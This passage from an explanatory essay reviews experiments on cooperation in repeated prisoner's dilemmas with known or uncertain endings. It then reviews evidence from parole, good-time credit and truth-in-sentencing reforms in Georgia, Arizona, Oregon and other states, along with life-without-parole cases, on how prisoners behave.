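In these experiments everyone knew which round was the last, so they can't show how much cooperation a known end destroys. Measuring that requires comparing the same game with and without a known last round. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2004) made this comparison with 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Some played games of exactly one, two or four rounds. For others, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game would continue, with the probabilities set so that these games would also last one, two or four rounds on average. The table leaves out the first three games of each kind, when subjects were still learning how the game worked.

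| Length of the game | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 2 | Cooperation in round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 2 rounds | 13% | 7% | |
| Random, 2 expected | 31% | 26% | |
| Exactly 4 rounds | 35% | 22% | 11% |
| Random, 4 expected | 46% | 41% | 35% |

In the longer games, both groups could expect four rounds, but only one group knew which round would be the last. That group already cooperated less in round one. In round four, 11 percent of them cooperated, about 70 percent less than the 35 percent in the group whose game might continue. Their rate was close to the 9 or 10 percent seen in single-round games. The two groups consisted of different people, but they cooperated about equally often in the single-round games, so differences between the people probably don't explain the gap.

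Dal Bó also tested whether small changes in payoffs matter when they push a game across the threshold for cooperation. In both versions of his game, a lone defector got 100 points and the exploited player 10. Mutual cooperation earned each player 65 points in the first version and 75 in the second, while mutual defection earned each 35 and 45. By the calculation used earlier for endless games, cooperation is sustainable if the probability of another round is at least 54 percent in the first version and 45 percent in the second. When the probability was 50 percent, both players cooperated in 3 percent of rounds in the first version and 19 percent in the second. When it was 75 percent, above both thresholds, both cooperated in 21 percent of rounds in the first version and 26 percent in the second.

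The threshold is therefore real, but most pairs failed to cooperate even above it. This fits the theory, since mutual defection remains an equilibrium however likely another round is. So an experimenter who sees a player defect can't conclude that the player had nothing to gain by cooperating.

Two players can also both know that a game will end without having common knowledge of which round is the last. In one experiment, one player received the true number of rounds and the other received a number that was five too low. A player who received the number ten could therefore be in a game of ten or fifteen rounds. Cooperating until the next-to-last round is an equilibrium in this game, and so is defecting throughout. Many subjects cooperated beyond the round number they had received. It is unclear how much the private signals contributed to this, because people also cooperate for many rounds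 when the last round is common knowledge. But the result is consistent with the theoretical point that doubts about what the other player knows can stop backward induction.

### Who still cooperates in the last round

Cooperation can fall in the last round for two reasons. Some players cooperate only for the sake of later rounds, so they stop when none remain. Others are happy to return cooperation at any time but stop because they expect their partner to. In an ordinary experiment, both kinds of player look the same.

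Reuben and Suetens (2012), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, found a way to tell the two kinds of cooperation apart. They paired 180 students at Tilburg University, and one player in each pair moved first. In the main group of 30 pairs, the second mover made four decisions in advance for every round, choosing how to respond to cooperation and to defection, both if the game continued and if this was the last round. The first mover also made separate choices for a last round and for any other round. The players learned whether the game would go on only after they had made these choices.

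Each player earned 22 points if both cooperated and 15 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 33 and the other 10. The chance of another round was 60 percent, just below the 61 percent needed to sustain cooperation between players known to be selfish. Anyone who cooperated strategically was therefore relying on the possibility that the other player was not entirely selfish, as in the 1982 reputation model.

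| What the second mover chose | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Always defect | 44% |
| Return cooperation, but defect in the last round | 33% |
| Return cooperation in every round, including the last | 6% |
| Always cooperate | Under 5% |
| Other combinations | 13% |

Strategic cooperators, who returned cooperation only while the game continued, were thus several times as common as people who returned it to the end, and they made 57 percent of the second movers' cooperative choices. Most subjects were also consistent. Of the second movers who planned to defect in a last round, 89 percent planned to do so again when the next round came.

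Counting both players, 48 percent cooperated if the game continued and 15 percent if it was the last round, so 69 percent of cooperation disappeared. But first movers had to guess what their partners would do, and some may have defected because they expected their partners to defect. A cleaner comparison uses only second movers who knew their partner had cooperated. Their cooperation rate fell from 48 to 21 percent, a loss of 56 percent of cooperation.

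Even this may overstate how many people are generous at the end. About half of the 21 percent neither consistently returned cooperation nor always cooperated. Some, for example, defected as long as the game continued but returned cooperation in the last round. Neither strategy nor kindness easily explains this behavior, and these players may have been confused.

Reuben and Suetens also ran two control groups in which subjects learned before each round whether it was the last. Cooperation fell from 39 to 25 percent in one group and from 42 to 20 percent in the other, relative drops of only 36 and 52 percent. With 30 pairs in each group, chance could easily explain the differences between groups. No single figure is therefore a reliable estimate of the normal share of cooperation that is strategic, though the share was more than half in most of these comparisons.

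Second movers' strategic cooperation influenced first movers, who cooperated in 79 percent of continuing rounds after the second mover had cooperated and in 28 percent after he had defected. But it did not increase second movers' earnings. Given how first movers behaved, a second mover who returned cooperation until the last round could expect to earn 48.0 points, compared with 48.1 for one who always defected.

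### Returning cooperation out of habit

This near tie raises the possibility that people who look strategic haven't worked out their interests. *Instrumental Reciprocity as an Error* (Reuben and Suetens, 2018) tested this with 142 students at Northwestern University. Each pair played one round and then, with probability one half, a second and final round. Returning cooperation in the first round and defecting in the second was never the most profitable plan, whatever the first mover did.

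A lone defector got 50 points, while each player got 25 for mutual defection and 37 for mutual cooperation. The situation most favourable to cooperation is one where the first mover cooperates now and will cooperate again only if the second mover does. A second mover who cooperates then gets 37 points now and an even chance of 50 later, for an expected total of 62. One who defects gets 50 now and an even chance of 25 later, for an expected total of 62.5, which is half a point more. In another version, mutual cooperation earned only 30 points, and the gap was 7.5 points.

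After ten or more games, 19 percent of second movers' plans in the first version were still to return cooperation and then defect in the final round, compared with 6 percent in the second version, where the mistake was more expensive. In each version, 14 percent returned cooperation in both rounds.

People who cooperate for a future reward seem to respond to its size, even when they misjudge whether it is large enough. The small group who also return cooperation at the end did not respond to this change in payoffs. Reuben and Suetens suggest that the mistaken group may be following a habit from everyday life, where people who return a favour often meet again. They show that the small cost of the mistake can't by itself explain why it was so common. If they are right, the habit is unusual because it includes ceasing to cooperate when there is no future.

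The two versions also show why the share of cooperation lost at the end varies so much. When a first mover had cooperated, experienced second movers in the better-paid version cooperated 35 percent of the time in round one and 19 percent in round two, a drop of nearly half. In the other version, the rate fell only from 21 to 19 percent, or about a tenth. The drop was smaller because the reward was poor and most strategic cooperators had already given up before the last round, not because the group was more loyal.

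### Playing against a robot

Even in carefully designed experiments, players' motives are hard to identify when their partner is human. Players may sympathize with the partner, expect sympathy in return, or be unsure what the partner will do. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed most of these complications by having 100 students at the University of California, Irvine, play online against a robot. The students knew that the robot would cooperate until they defected and then defect for the rest of the game.

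Each student played 24 games, four at each of six probabilities of another round between 10 and 70 percent. Mutual cooperation earned a student 75 points, defecting against a cooperating robot earned 120, and mutual defection earned 30. Cooperating in every round was profitable if the chance of another round was above 50 percent, and defecting in every round was profitable if it was below.

When the chance of another round was 70 percent, 76 percent of students cooperated in the first round. When it was 10 percent, only 9.5 percent did, a fall of nearly nine tenths. Cooperation fell less in most of the experiments with human partners, which suggests that much of the cooperation remaining at the end of those games is a response to the other person. The comparison is rough because a 10 percent chance of another round is not quite the same as none.

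The students did not switch from cooperation to defection at 50 percent, where in theory they should have. On average, they began 11.5 games by cooperating, although cooperating was profitable in only eight. They also stopped cooperating too early in the games where it was worthwhile. After the first round, perfect play required cooperating in 18 of the remaining 24 decisions, but the average student cooperated in 12.6.

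Duffy and colleagues think that many students were "sniping", or trying to defect in the round that turns out to be the last. A student who guessed every ending correctly could have earned 4,680 points, compared with 4,050 for someone who followed the best available plan. But the endings were random and the chance of another round never changed, so students had nothing to base a guess on. Sniping was not simply confusion, because students who did well on a test of careful thinking were more likely to snipe. Those students were also less likely to make the mistake of cooperating again after a defection, when the robot would never return to cooperating. More than half of all students made that mistake at least once.

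Cooperation also declined in Dal Bó's random games, from 46 percent in round one to 35 percent in round four. Players may have feared that their partners were about to defect, but in the robot experiment people became less cooperative over time even without that fear. A promiser who keeps the end date uncertain can therefore remove much of the end effect, but probably not all of it, because some agents will act on their own guesses about the date.

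### Testing the reputation explanation

Andreoni and Miller found more cooperation in ten-round games than in single-round games, and more in early rounds than in late ones. Both results agree with the 1982 theory that selfish players imitate cooperative ones until the end is near. But people who learn threshold strategies by trial and error produce the same pattern. Cooper and co-authors (1996) looked at individuals in a similar experiment and found that only about 25 percent behaved as the theory predicts.

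Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt (1988) found better evidence for the theory in a repeated investment game. They gave a few second movers payoffs that made honesty profitable, so the others had someone to imitate. First movers behaved as if a further 17 percent of second movers were honest by nature. Camerer and Weigelt then ran new sessions in which nobody had a financial reason to be honest, and the theory predicted behaviour well when they assumed that the same 17 percent were honest by nature. But when Neral and Ochs (1992) changed the second movers' payoffs in this kind of game, players adjusted in the opposite direction from the theory's prediction.

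A later experiment at Ohio State University tried to destroy reputations directly by revealing players' past choices. In the experiment, 264 students played five ten-round games with different partners, then five more with new ones. In half of the sessions, both players in the later games could see every choice the other had made in the first five, while in the rest only the second mover could see his partner's record. The students didn't know during the first five games that anyone would see their choices later, so selfish players had no reason to hide their selfishness in the last rounds.

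Cooperation rose slightly once first movers could see that a partner was selfish, whereas it should have collapsed if it depends on uncertainty about whether partners are selfish. Among first movers who had mostly started by defecting, 73 percent mostly started by cooperating once they could see their partners' records, compared with 32 percent of those who could not. Only 26 percent of the second movers who had been selfish according to their records went on to refuse cooperation from the start.

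First movers who had been trusting in the earlier games cooperated for fewer rounds with partners whose records showed a history of defecting. They seem to have used the records to predict how long a partner would cooperate, and even a selfish partner who usually waits until round eight to defect is worth cooperating with for several rounds.

This suggests a simpler account than the reputation model, in which a player needs no theory of the other's type or of what the other thinks about her. Suppose Anna thinks Ben is equally likely to start defecting in any of the ten rounds. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier dilemma (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the other if only one defects). If both are still cooperating when round seven begins, Anna can expect 7 points from defecting at once and 7.25 from waiting one more round. In round eight,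 she can expect 5.67 from defecting and 5.33 from waiting. So she plans to cooperate for seven rounds and then defect.

Kagel and McGee (2016) had teams of two play against each other and found direct signs of such reasoning in the messages between teammates. Teams tried to guess when their opponents would defect and to defect one round earlier, but they didn't consider that their opponents might be planning the same thing. The messages also didn't show anyone trying to pass for a cooperative type. This is consistent with the simulations by Embrey and colleagues, in which removing the most cooperative subjects made cooperation unravel only a little faster.

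The 1982 model may therefore correctly predict when people stop cooperating but give the wrong reason why they started. More recently, researchers have asked people directly for their plans and beliefs. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026), which studies how many steps people reason ahead about one another, 394 students at Purdue University chose among ten strategies in each of 25 games. The chance of another round was always 75 percent, so the experiment doesn't show how people plan for a known end. Researchers could study that with the same method by fixing the number of rounds.

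### Cents and minutes

The stakes in these experiments were very small. In Dal Bó's games, a player who defected against a cooperating partner gained 25 or 35 points, worth about 13 or 18 cents. In the robot games, a student who defected from the start when the chance of another round was 70 percent could expect to lose 60 cents, and there was only a one in four chance that the game would count towards his pay. Someone who cooperates in the last round may be willing to give up a few cents to feel decent, but that doesn't show what he would do if defecting brought him a month's income or protected him from an attack. The experiments also don't show how hard people would work to keep a large reward, since players may not bother to think carefully about such small sums.

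The experiments were also short. Sessions took about 45 minutes at Tilburg, where the average game lasted 2.7 rounds, and about an hour and a half at New York University. In experiments with many games, a student who lost one partner's cooperation soon started again with a new partner, so he was never without something to earn for long. A prisoner who loses his chance of parole, by contrast, may have years in which to become bitter, form new habits or find other reasons to behave.

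Students also had a much easier problem. They knew the payoffs and usually the exact chance of another round. They risked only what they could earn in that session, and none had spent ten years working towards a reward before learning that it was gone.

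## What happened when prisons changed the rules for early release

A prisoner hoping for early release has far more to lose than a student playing for a few cents. From the early 1990s, many American states passed truth-in-sentencing laws, which make prisoners serve all or most of the sentence the judge gave them. These laws came close to an experiment that no researcher could run, in which half the prisoners in a state lose the chance of parole. Parole had few supporters by then. According to Route Fifty's *The possibility of parole* (2024), some critics feared that parole boards could discriminate without answering to anyone, while others thought that parole was soft on crime.

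### Comparing prisoners on either side of a date

States usually deny parole to people who committed worse crimes, so a simple comparison of prisoners who can get parole with those who can't would be misleading. A new rule with a fixed starting date allows a fairer comparison. Two people who commit the same crime a few days apart are probably much alike, but if the rule starts between those days, only one of them can earn early release. If, among many such people, conduct in prison differs sharply between those whose crimes came just before the starting date and those whose crimes came just after, the rule is the likely cause. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

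Comparing prisoners under the old and new rules works best when the date of the crime determines which rule applies, since nobody can change that date afterwards. The date of conviction is less reliable. A defendant who hears in November that a stricter rule starts in January may hurry to plead guilty in December, and defendants who do this may differ from those who don't.

Another method, difference in differences, compares the prisoners affected by a rule with a group that was not affected. Suppose returns to prison rise from 20 to 27 percent among robbers, who lost parole, and from 25 to 27 percent among burglars, who kept it. The burglars' increase of 2 points presumably comes from something that affected everyone, such as stricter policing. The rule then accounts for the other 5 points of the robbers' increase, provided the two groups would have changed by the same amount without it.

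With both methods, some of the measured effect could come from resentment rather than from the loss of a reason to behave. Prisoners under the old and new rules lived in the same prisons at the same time, so a man who lost his chance of parole may have had a cellmate who kept his.

### Taking away the hope of parole

In 1997 Georgia's Department of Corrections announced that people convicted of certain crimes after 31 December would have to serve at least 90 percent of their sentences. The list included child molestation and manslaughter, but assault, battery and robbery made up more than half of the cases. The parole board could still decide when to release people during the last tenth of these sentences, and it kept its power over everyone convicted of other crimes. A state court declared the rule unconstitutional in 2006. *How Should Inmates Be Released from Prison?* (Kuziemko, 2013) compares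 people sentenced for the listed crimes between 1993 and 2001 with people sentenced for other, generally less serious crimes in the same years.

The average prisoner on the list had already been serving almost 90 percent of his sentence, so the rule hardly changed how long he stayed. It mattered to the minority whom the board used to release early. The share of the sentence served rose from about three quarters to 90 percent for a prisoner at the 25th percentile, and from about half to more than 80 percent for one at the 10th. Sentences for the listed crimes were also getting shorter, and the time prisoners served rose by only two months compared with the other group. Kuziemko therefore thinks of the reform as taking away the hope of being among the lucky fifth or so who got 20 to 30 percent off.

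After the rule, people convicted of the listed crimes returned to prison more often. In the full sample, limited for this analysis to people with sentences of up to five years, 21.9 percent returned within three years of release. Kuziemko estimates that the rule raised this rate by 6.5 percentage points for people convicted of the listed crimes, after allowing for differences in age, criminal record, time served and other characteristics. The estimate is 5.3 points without these adjustments, 6.0 if the comparison group includes only people with sentences of at least four years, and 7.1 if the two groups can follow different trends.

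She also found that the main characteristics of people imprisoned for the listed crimes did not change after the rule began. The extra two months in prison can't explain the increase either. In a different group of Georgia prisoners, she found that each additional month inside lowered the chance of returning by about 1.3 percentage points, so the longer stays should have reduced returns slightly.

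Conduct in prison seems to have got worse too, but the evidence for this is weaker. The average prisoner in the sample committed 0.94 infractions a year, though half committed 0.3 or fewer and the worst 1 percent committed at least 7.8. Across all prisoners, the estimated effect of the rule was 0.05 more infractions a year, with a standard error of 0.07, so it could easily be due to chance. When Kuziemko left out the worst 2 percent, the estimated effect was 0.10 more a year on an average of 0.77, or about 13 percent, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The share of prisoners with any infraction also rose, by 2.4 percentage points on an average of 57 percent.

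Kuziemko has a reason for leaving out the prisoners who broke the rules constantly, though dropping awkward observations is often a bad sign. These prisoners had little hope of parole even before the reform. They had already forfeited the reward, so the theory predicts that they wouldn't respond to its removal. A comparison of medians, which a few extreme cases can't distort, also shows an increase. Still, the worst-behaved prisoners' infraction rates vary so much that they could hide almost any effect, which would explain the weak result in the full sample just as well.

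Prisoners also completed fewer rehabilitation programmes, by about 0.13 a year on an average of 0.58. Kuziemko is more cautious about this result because prisons were getting better at recording completions during those years. When she used only the three years before and the three years after the change, the fall was 0.06 on an average of 0.67. She also warns that the drop in completions may not be why people returned to prison. Someone hoping for parole might also turn to religion or get back in touch with his family, and prison records don't show either.

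Parole can only encourage good conduct if the board can tell who has changed. Georgia's board seems to have been able to do this to some extent. In March 1981 the state freed hundreds of prisoners before the dates the board had chosen for them. Kuziemko followed 519 of them and found that, among people who had served equally long, those whom the board had wanted to keep longer were more likely to return to prison. Their age, criminal record and offence explained only a small part of this difference, so the board was also using other information. The prisons did not yet keep records of infractions and programmes, so she couldn't find out how much good conduct counted with the board, or how much prisoners stood to gain from it.

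Arizona made a larger change. For crimes committed between October 1978 and the end of 1993, prisoners could earn one day of credit for every two or three days served. For crimes committed from 1 January 1994, they can earn one day for every six, according to the Arizona Department of Corrections' *Inmate Release Eligibility System* (2021). This cut the reduction for full credits from a third or a quarter of a sentence to a seventh. The state also ended regular parole for the later crimes; the department lists board-granted releases only for offences committed before 1994. Prisoners could still forfeit their credits by breaking the rules, under the Arizona Revised Statutes' *Earned release credits; forfeiture; restoration* (2012).

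*Truth in Sentencing, Incentives and Recidivism* (Macdonald, 2024) compares people who committed crimes just before and just after this date. Judges had responded to the new law by shortening sentences by 20 percent, so the time people served stayed roughly the same. For example, under the old law, a man with a 60-month sentence who earned one day of credit for every two served would leave after 40 months. Under the new law, a judge would give him 48 months and he would leave after about 41. He could then lose only about 7 months of credit by misbehaving, compared with 20 under the old law.

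Prisoners behaved worse when they had less to lose. Macdonald estimates that infractions rose by 22 to 55 percent, enrolment in education fell by 24 percent, and people were 4.8 percentage points more likely to reoffend after release. He attributes these effects mainly to the loss of incentives, because the length of stay did not change at the cut-off and the kind of person presumably did not either.

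His exact figures may still change, because the 2024 paper is unpublished and Macdonald's 2021 thesis, *Essays in the economics of crime*, gave different estimates. In the thesis, infractions rose by 50 percent, enrolment fell by 20 percent and returns to prison rose by 7 points. Violent infractions among serious offenders rose by 150 to 200 percent. This can be consistent with the results from Georgia, where the worst-behaved prisoners apparently didn't respond. Someone who committed a serious crime may behave well in prison, and early release is worth more to him because his sentence is long.

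Another chapter of the thesis shows why returns to prison can be a misleading measure of crime. When North Carolina began supervising people after release, those under supervision went back to prison 36 percent more often within three years, although they were less likely to be convicted of a new crime. Many had only broken the conditions of their supervision. Green-Lowe (2022), in *The consequences of Truth in Sentencing*, notes that Georgia's 90 percent rule reduced the time people spent on parole, which would have given them fewer chances to break parole conditions. Returns to prison therefore probably make the rule's effect look smaller than it was.

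Florida saw similar results after it began requiring prisoners to serve 85 percent of their sentences. Bales and Miller (2012) found that prisoners under the new rule were more likely to commit violent, property and disorderly infractions. Memory and co-authors (1999) reported much the same in North Carolina after the state introduced fixed sentences.

### Making the reward larger or smaller

Oregon abolished parole in 1989 and instead let most prisoners earn up to 20 percent off their sentences. From 2009, it repeatedly changed the maximum between 20 and 30 percent, mainly to save money. *Inmate Responses to Incentives for Good Behavior*, a preliminary draft by Hansen, Lee and Waddell (2015), uses these changes to test whether prisoners behave better when they can earn more time off.

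The sample consists of 7,369 men who committed crimes between July 2009 and June 2013. For one group of crimes, the maximum sentence reduction was 30 percent for those committed before 17 February 2010 and 20 percent for later ones. For a larger group of mostly less serious crimes, the maximum also fell to 20 percent on that date but returned to 30 percent for crimes committed from 1 July 2011. The difference between the two rates is 91 days on the average sentence of 910 days.

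This gave Hansen and colleagues three comparisons, and major misconduct did not change significantly in any of them. They also looked separately at prisoners of different ages, races, education levels and predicted risks of reoffending, and found no clear response in any group.

Oregon's six-month reviews allowed another test. If a prisoner loses the whole period's credit for a lapse at any time, he should be most careful the day before a review, when he has only one more day to behave, and least careful the day after, when he has six months ahead of him.

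Hansen and colleagues compared the 89 days before each review with the 89 days after it and found no such change. Misconduct did fall on the day before the review, especially among prisoners who could earn credits. But it also fell on the day after, when they had the least reason to be careful. A good review may have encouraged some of them for a day, but this can't be the whole explanation, because misconduct also fell among prisoners who had just lost credits. Some of those prisoners may have been in solitary confinement, where they had little opportunity to break rules.

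Hansen and colleagues interpret these results inconsistently in their draft. In the abstract, they conclude that misconduct is largely unresponsive to the incentives, which their estimates support, but in the conclusion they write that conduct is significantly worse right after a review and that prisoners do respond.

The average could also be unchanged because two opposite effects offset each other. As a review gets closer, a prisoner with a clean record has more reason to be careful, but one who has already lost the credit for that period has no such reason until the next period begins. The number of prisoners who have lost their credit can only grow during the six months, so their behaviour may cancel out the improvement among the others. Analysing the two groups separately would help to test this.

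Other studies of credits also disagree. Emshoff and Davidson (1987) found no change in misconduct or rioting after Michigan stopped letting good-time credits shorten prisoners' minimum sentences. Drake and co-authors (2009) studied Washington's decision to raise the maximum time off a sentence from 33 to 50 percent for certain non-violent offenders. Those who went to prison after the change committed fewer felonies once released, though no fewer violent ones. This suggests a larger reward can help, but it doesn't show whether these prisoners behaved better in prison.

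### Prisoners who lose credits

Prisoners in one Midwestern state receive, on arrival, six months of good time for each year of their sentence. A disciplinary committee can take away up to two years of it for a serious offence such as assault. Researchers followed 1,410 people who entered prison there in 2009 and broke at least one rule. By July 2014, they had committed 13,595 violations.

The committees took away good time for only 6 percent of these violations. When they did, most losses were between 15 and 45 days, and the average was about 42. Across all violations, the average loss was about two and a half days. A prisoner in this state can have years of good time and still risk very little of it by breaking a rule once. The two-and-a-half-day average includes many minor violations, such as tobacco violations, and the expected loss for an assault was probably higher.

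Losing good time could improve or worsen a prisoner's later conduct. He may be more careful because he now knows that the committee is willing to punish him, or he may become angry, start to see himself as a troublemaker, and be less willing to cooperate.

The researchers compared the same people before and after they lost good time, and found them about one percentage point less likely to commit misconduct in a given week after the loss. The number of previous losses made little difference. Even this small improvement may not be due to the loss. Committees take good time away after people have behaved unusually badly, and many of those people would probably have calmed down anyway. They usually received another punishment too, sometimes segregation.

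The researchers also matched 183 people who lost good time in their first year with similar people who broke a rule but kept theirs. Those who lost it were about 10 percentage points more likely to break another rule and 13 points more likely to commit a violent violation. But losing good time keeps people in prison longer, which gives them more time to break rules. Once the researchers accounted for this, the difference in overall misconduct was no longer significant and the difference in violence was small. The number of violations per month was about the same in both groups.

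Few of these prisoners had lost all their early release. A prisoner who loses 30 days of it can still lose another 30 next month, so he has much the same reason to behave as before. The results therefore can't show how someone behaves after losing his entire reward, which is what happened to the prisoner who was promised a single lump sum.

### Why prisoners responded in some states and not in others

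One possible explanation is that abolishing a reward has a much larger effect than changing its size. Suppose the smallest reward that would make good conduct worthwhile ranges from 5 to 15, depending on the prisoner. A reward of 20 is enough for all of them, so raising it to 30 improves nothing, but abolishing it removes everyone's reason to behave. If so, Oregon's prisoners didn't respond because a 20 percent sentence reduction was already enough for nearly everyone whom credits could influence.

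This may be part of the answer, but the reforms don't fall into clear groups. Arizona reduced its credits instead of abolishing them. Georgia took away parole only for the first 90 percent of a sentence, and most prisoners had never received it that early. Georgia's change was smaller than Oregon's when measured by the average time off that prisoners could expect. A one-in-five chance of getting 25 percent off a sentence amounts to 5 percent off on average.

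| State | Change in expected time off | Who decided | Recorded misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | Fell by about 5% of the sentence | Parole board | Up about 13%, leaving out the worst-behaved |
| Arizona | Fell by 11% to 19% of the sentence, plus any chance of parole | Credit rules and parole board | Up 22% to 55% |
| Oregon | Rose or fell by 10% of the sentence | Credit rules | No clear change |

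The more important difference may be how much the reward depended on conduct. Georgia's board could release one prisoner halfway through his sentence and keep another to the end. In Oregon, 90 percent of reviews ended with full credit, and the prison told new arrivals to expect that.

Oregon's prisoners committed major misconduct on 0.3 percent of days, or about once a year per prisoner. Since so few reviews led to a loss of credit, either a few men committed most of the misconduct or much of it went without any loss. If a few men were responsible, most of the others were already behaving, and a larger credit could improve little. If prisoners often kept their credit after misconduct, the credit was nearly guaranteed, so raising it from 20 to 30 percent gave them little more reason to behave.

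A parole board's discretion may also encourage prisoners to do more than avoid major misconduct, which was all they had to do to keep a credit in Oregon. Prisoners who don't know exactly what will persuade a board may also take courses, stay out of minor trouble and make plans for a job. Kuziemko suggests that discretion could work better than fixed credits if prisoners need different things to reform and know best what helps them. If the same programmes help everyone, she thinks credits for completing them might be better.

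Michigan fits this explanation, since its parole board still decided when to release people after the minimum sentence, and conduct didn't change when the credits ended. Hansen and colleagues cite Florida as evidence about prisoners who can't get parole, but the 85 percent rule also limited good-time credits, which makes the result harder to interpret. If the loss of credits caused the extra infractions there, fixed credits can affect conduct. The Arizona evidence can't separate the two effects because the state cut credits and ended parole on the same day.

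Impatience is a less convincing explanation. Before looking at the data, Kuziemko thought prisoners might ignore parole because people who commit crimes seem to care little about the distant future. But the Georgia prisoners did respond, and their reward was not obviously closer than the one in Oregon, where the average sentence was two and a half years. Impatience may have weakened the response in both states, but it can't easily explain why only Georgia shows one.

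The Oregon draft may also have missed a moderate effect of the larger credit on misconduct. The date of a man's crime didn't fully determine which credit he got. Crossing the cut-off date changed the share of men with the 30 percent credit by 69 percentage points in one comparison and by 47 and 40 points in the other two. If the larger credit reduced misconduct by 13 percent, these comparisons would show a reduction of only 5 to 9 percent. Hansen and colleagues describe one of their main estimates as somewhat imprecise, and some of their estimates for smaller groups were large but not statistically significant.

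The increases elsewhere could partly reflect changes in reporting, because an infraction enters the records only if an officer reports it. When Georgia announced its rule, the head of the officers' union asked what "carrot or stick" would be left. Officers who could no longer warn a prisoner that he was risking his parole may have written more reports about the same conduct. More reporting is unlikely to explain everything, since reoffending after release also rose in Arizona and returns to prison rose in Georgia.

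### The dispute over truth in sentencing

Opponents of truth in sentencing rely heavily on the Georgia and Arizona studies. *Truth in Sentencing Fact Sheet* (2024), from the campaign group FAMM, cites both and argues that such laws waste money by keeping people in prison long after they have stopped being dangerous. Green-Lowe reviewed hundreds of articles while Tennessee was considering a similar law and found only these two studies good enough to include.

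He concludes that people reoffended more because they had taken part in fewer rehabilitation programmes, but the evidence doesn't establish this. Infractions, programme participation and reoffending all changed at about the same time, and neither study separates the effect of missing a course from the effects of everything else people stopped doing once they couldn't earn early release. A state that made the courses compulsory might therefore not get the same benefit as one that rewarded people for choosing them.

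Kuziemko estimates that applying Georgia's rule to all crimes would have increased the state's prison population by about 10 percent. Nationally, this would cost about $5.5 billion a year, and she estimates that crime would rise by about 3 percent as a result. These figures are rough and based on the assumption that people convicted of theft or drug offences would respond in the same way as those convicted of assault and robbery.

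Supporters of truth in sentencing dispute the research. In January 2025 North Dakota's legislature was considering a bill to make prisoners serve a larger share of their sentences. In its *Supplementary Testimony of the Office of Attorney General* (2025), the state attorney general's office called the studies cited by the bill's opponents flawed and inapplicable. It argued that opponents had confused truth in sentencing with mandatory minimum sentences, that many studies fail to account for age and other differences between prisoners, and that results from one state may not apply in another.

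The last point is fair, since Georgia, Arizona and Oregon had such different results. The complaint about differences between prisoners is weaker against the Georgia and Arizona studies, which aren't named in the testimony. Kuziemko and Macdonald chose their methods to deal with this problem.

The office's main evidence is a 2022 report by the United States Sentencing Commission on 32,135 federal offenders who left prison or began probation in 2010. The odds of reoffending were about 18 percent lower for people with sentences of five to ten years, and 29 percent lower for those with more than ten years, than for similar people with shorter sentences. Below five years, the length of the sentence made no significant difference. But the federal system had abolished parole, so most of these people had no chance of it, and the report can't show what happens when prisoners lose that chance.

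Both sides could be right about the effect they emphasise. Kuziemko found that longer stays reduce returns to prison and that losing the chance of parole increases them. If her estimates applied to the same people, about five extra months in prison would offset the 6.5-point increase from losing parole. This is only a rough guide, because she measured the two effects in different groups. The state would also still have to pay for the extra months and deal with worse conduct in prison. A law that greatly lengthens stays might reduce reoffending overall, while one like Arizona's, which left stays unchanged, would only increase it.

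Truth in sentencing may also deter people who are not in prison. The office cites a 2016 working paper by Wei Long, who found that the growth of violent crime was 7 percent lower two years after states passed such laws. The laws could deter crime outside prison even if they make prisoners behave worse.

The office's most relevant evidence comes from Illinois, where researchers at Loyola University Chicago studied murderers' disciplinary records in 2009. The murderers averaged 22 disciplinary reports each, and those under truth in sentencing had almost 5 fewer than similar murderers who were not. The two groups were equally likely to have a report for a serious incident (about 55 percent) or for an assault (about 19 percent).

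This is the opposite of what happened in Arizona, and it counts against the view that losing early release always makes conduct worse. Murderers may be a special case, since most have so long to serve that the benefit of even a large reduction would be many years away. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, a day of freedom 20 years from now counts for about 12 percent as much as one today. The office cites the study as showing less violence, but the number of people with a report for assault didn't differ.

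The Loyola researchers recommended studying each state's law separately, because the result depends on which crimes the law covers and how judges respond. Louisiana will be a good state to study because its cut in good-time credits also depends on the date of the crime. Researchers will be able to compare people on either side of the cut-off, as Macdonald did in Arizona.

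## Prisoners who cannot be released, or do not expect to be

Most prisoners under truth-in-sentencing laws can still expect to leave one day, but those serving life without parole have no right to be considered for release, so they can't earn it through good conduct. If the hope of release keeps prisoners in order, those serving life without parole should behave worse than prisoners who expect to leave.

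Prison staff used to consider people serving life sentences among their easiest prisoners, but most of them could hope for parole. When states began to use life without parole more widely, some observers expected trouble. *Nothing to Lose?* (Sorensen and Reidy, 2019) quotes a 1982 warning about a "new breed of super-inmates" who would be violent and impossible to control. By 2016, 53,290 people in the United States were serving life without parole, more than four times as many as in 1992.

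Such predictions also matter at trials. In Texas and Oregon, a jury can sentence a defendant to death only if it thinks he will probably commit further violence, which in practice means violence in prison. *Capital Offenders in Texas Prisons* (Cunningham and Sorensen, 2007) describes a review of 155 Texas cases in which experts had testified that the defendant would be dangerous. The experts were wrong 95 percent of the time if "dangerous" meant committing an assault that left someone needing more than first aid.

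### Comparing life sentences

Sorensen and Wrinkle (1996), in *No Hope for Parole*, compared the disciplinary records of three groups of murderers in Missouri, two of which had no prospect of parole.

| Sentence | Prisoners | Average time observed | Share with an assault on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 93 | 6.6 years | 23.7% |
| Life without parole | 323 | 6.7 years | 17.6% |
| Life with parole | 232 | 7.1 years | 22.4% |

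The prisoners serving life without parole had the lowest assault rate, about five points below that of the prisoners whose sentences allowed parole. With groups of this size, that difference could easily be due to chance. But if life without parole had made prisoners ten points more likely to commit an assault, the increase would almost certainly have shown up in the results.

A later comparison from the same state seems to contradict the prediction even more strongly. In 1991 the Potosi Correctional Center began to let men with death sentences live among its other prisoners instead of on a separate death row. Cunningham, Reidy and Sorensen (2005), in *Is death row obsolete?*, found that over the next decade these men committed no murders or attempted murders in prison. They committed about 8 assaults a year per 100 prisoners, compared with about 10 for prisoners serving life without parole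 and 43 for those who could get parole.

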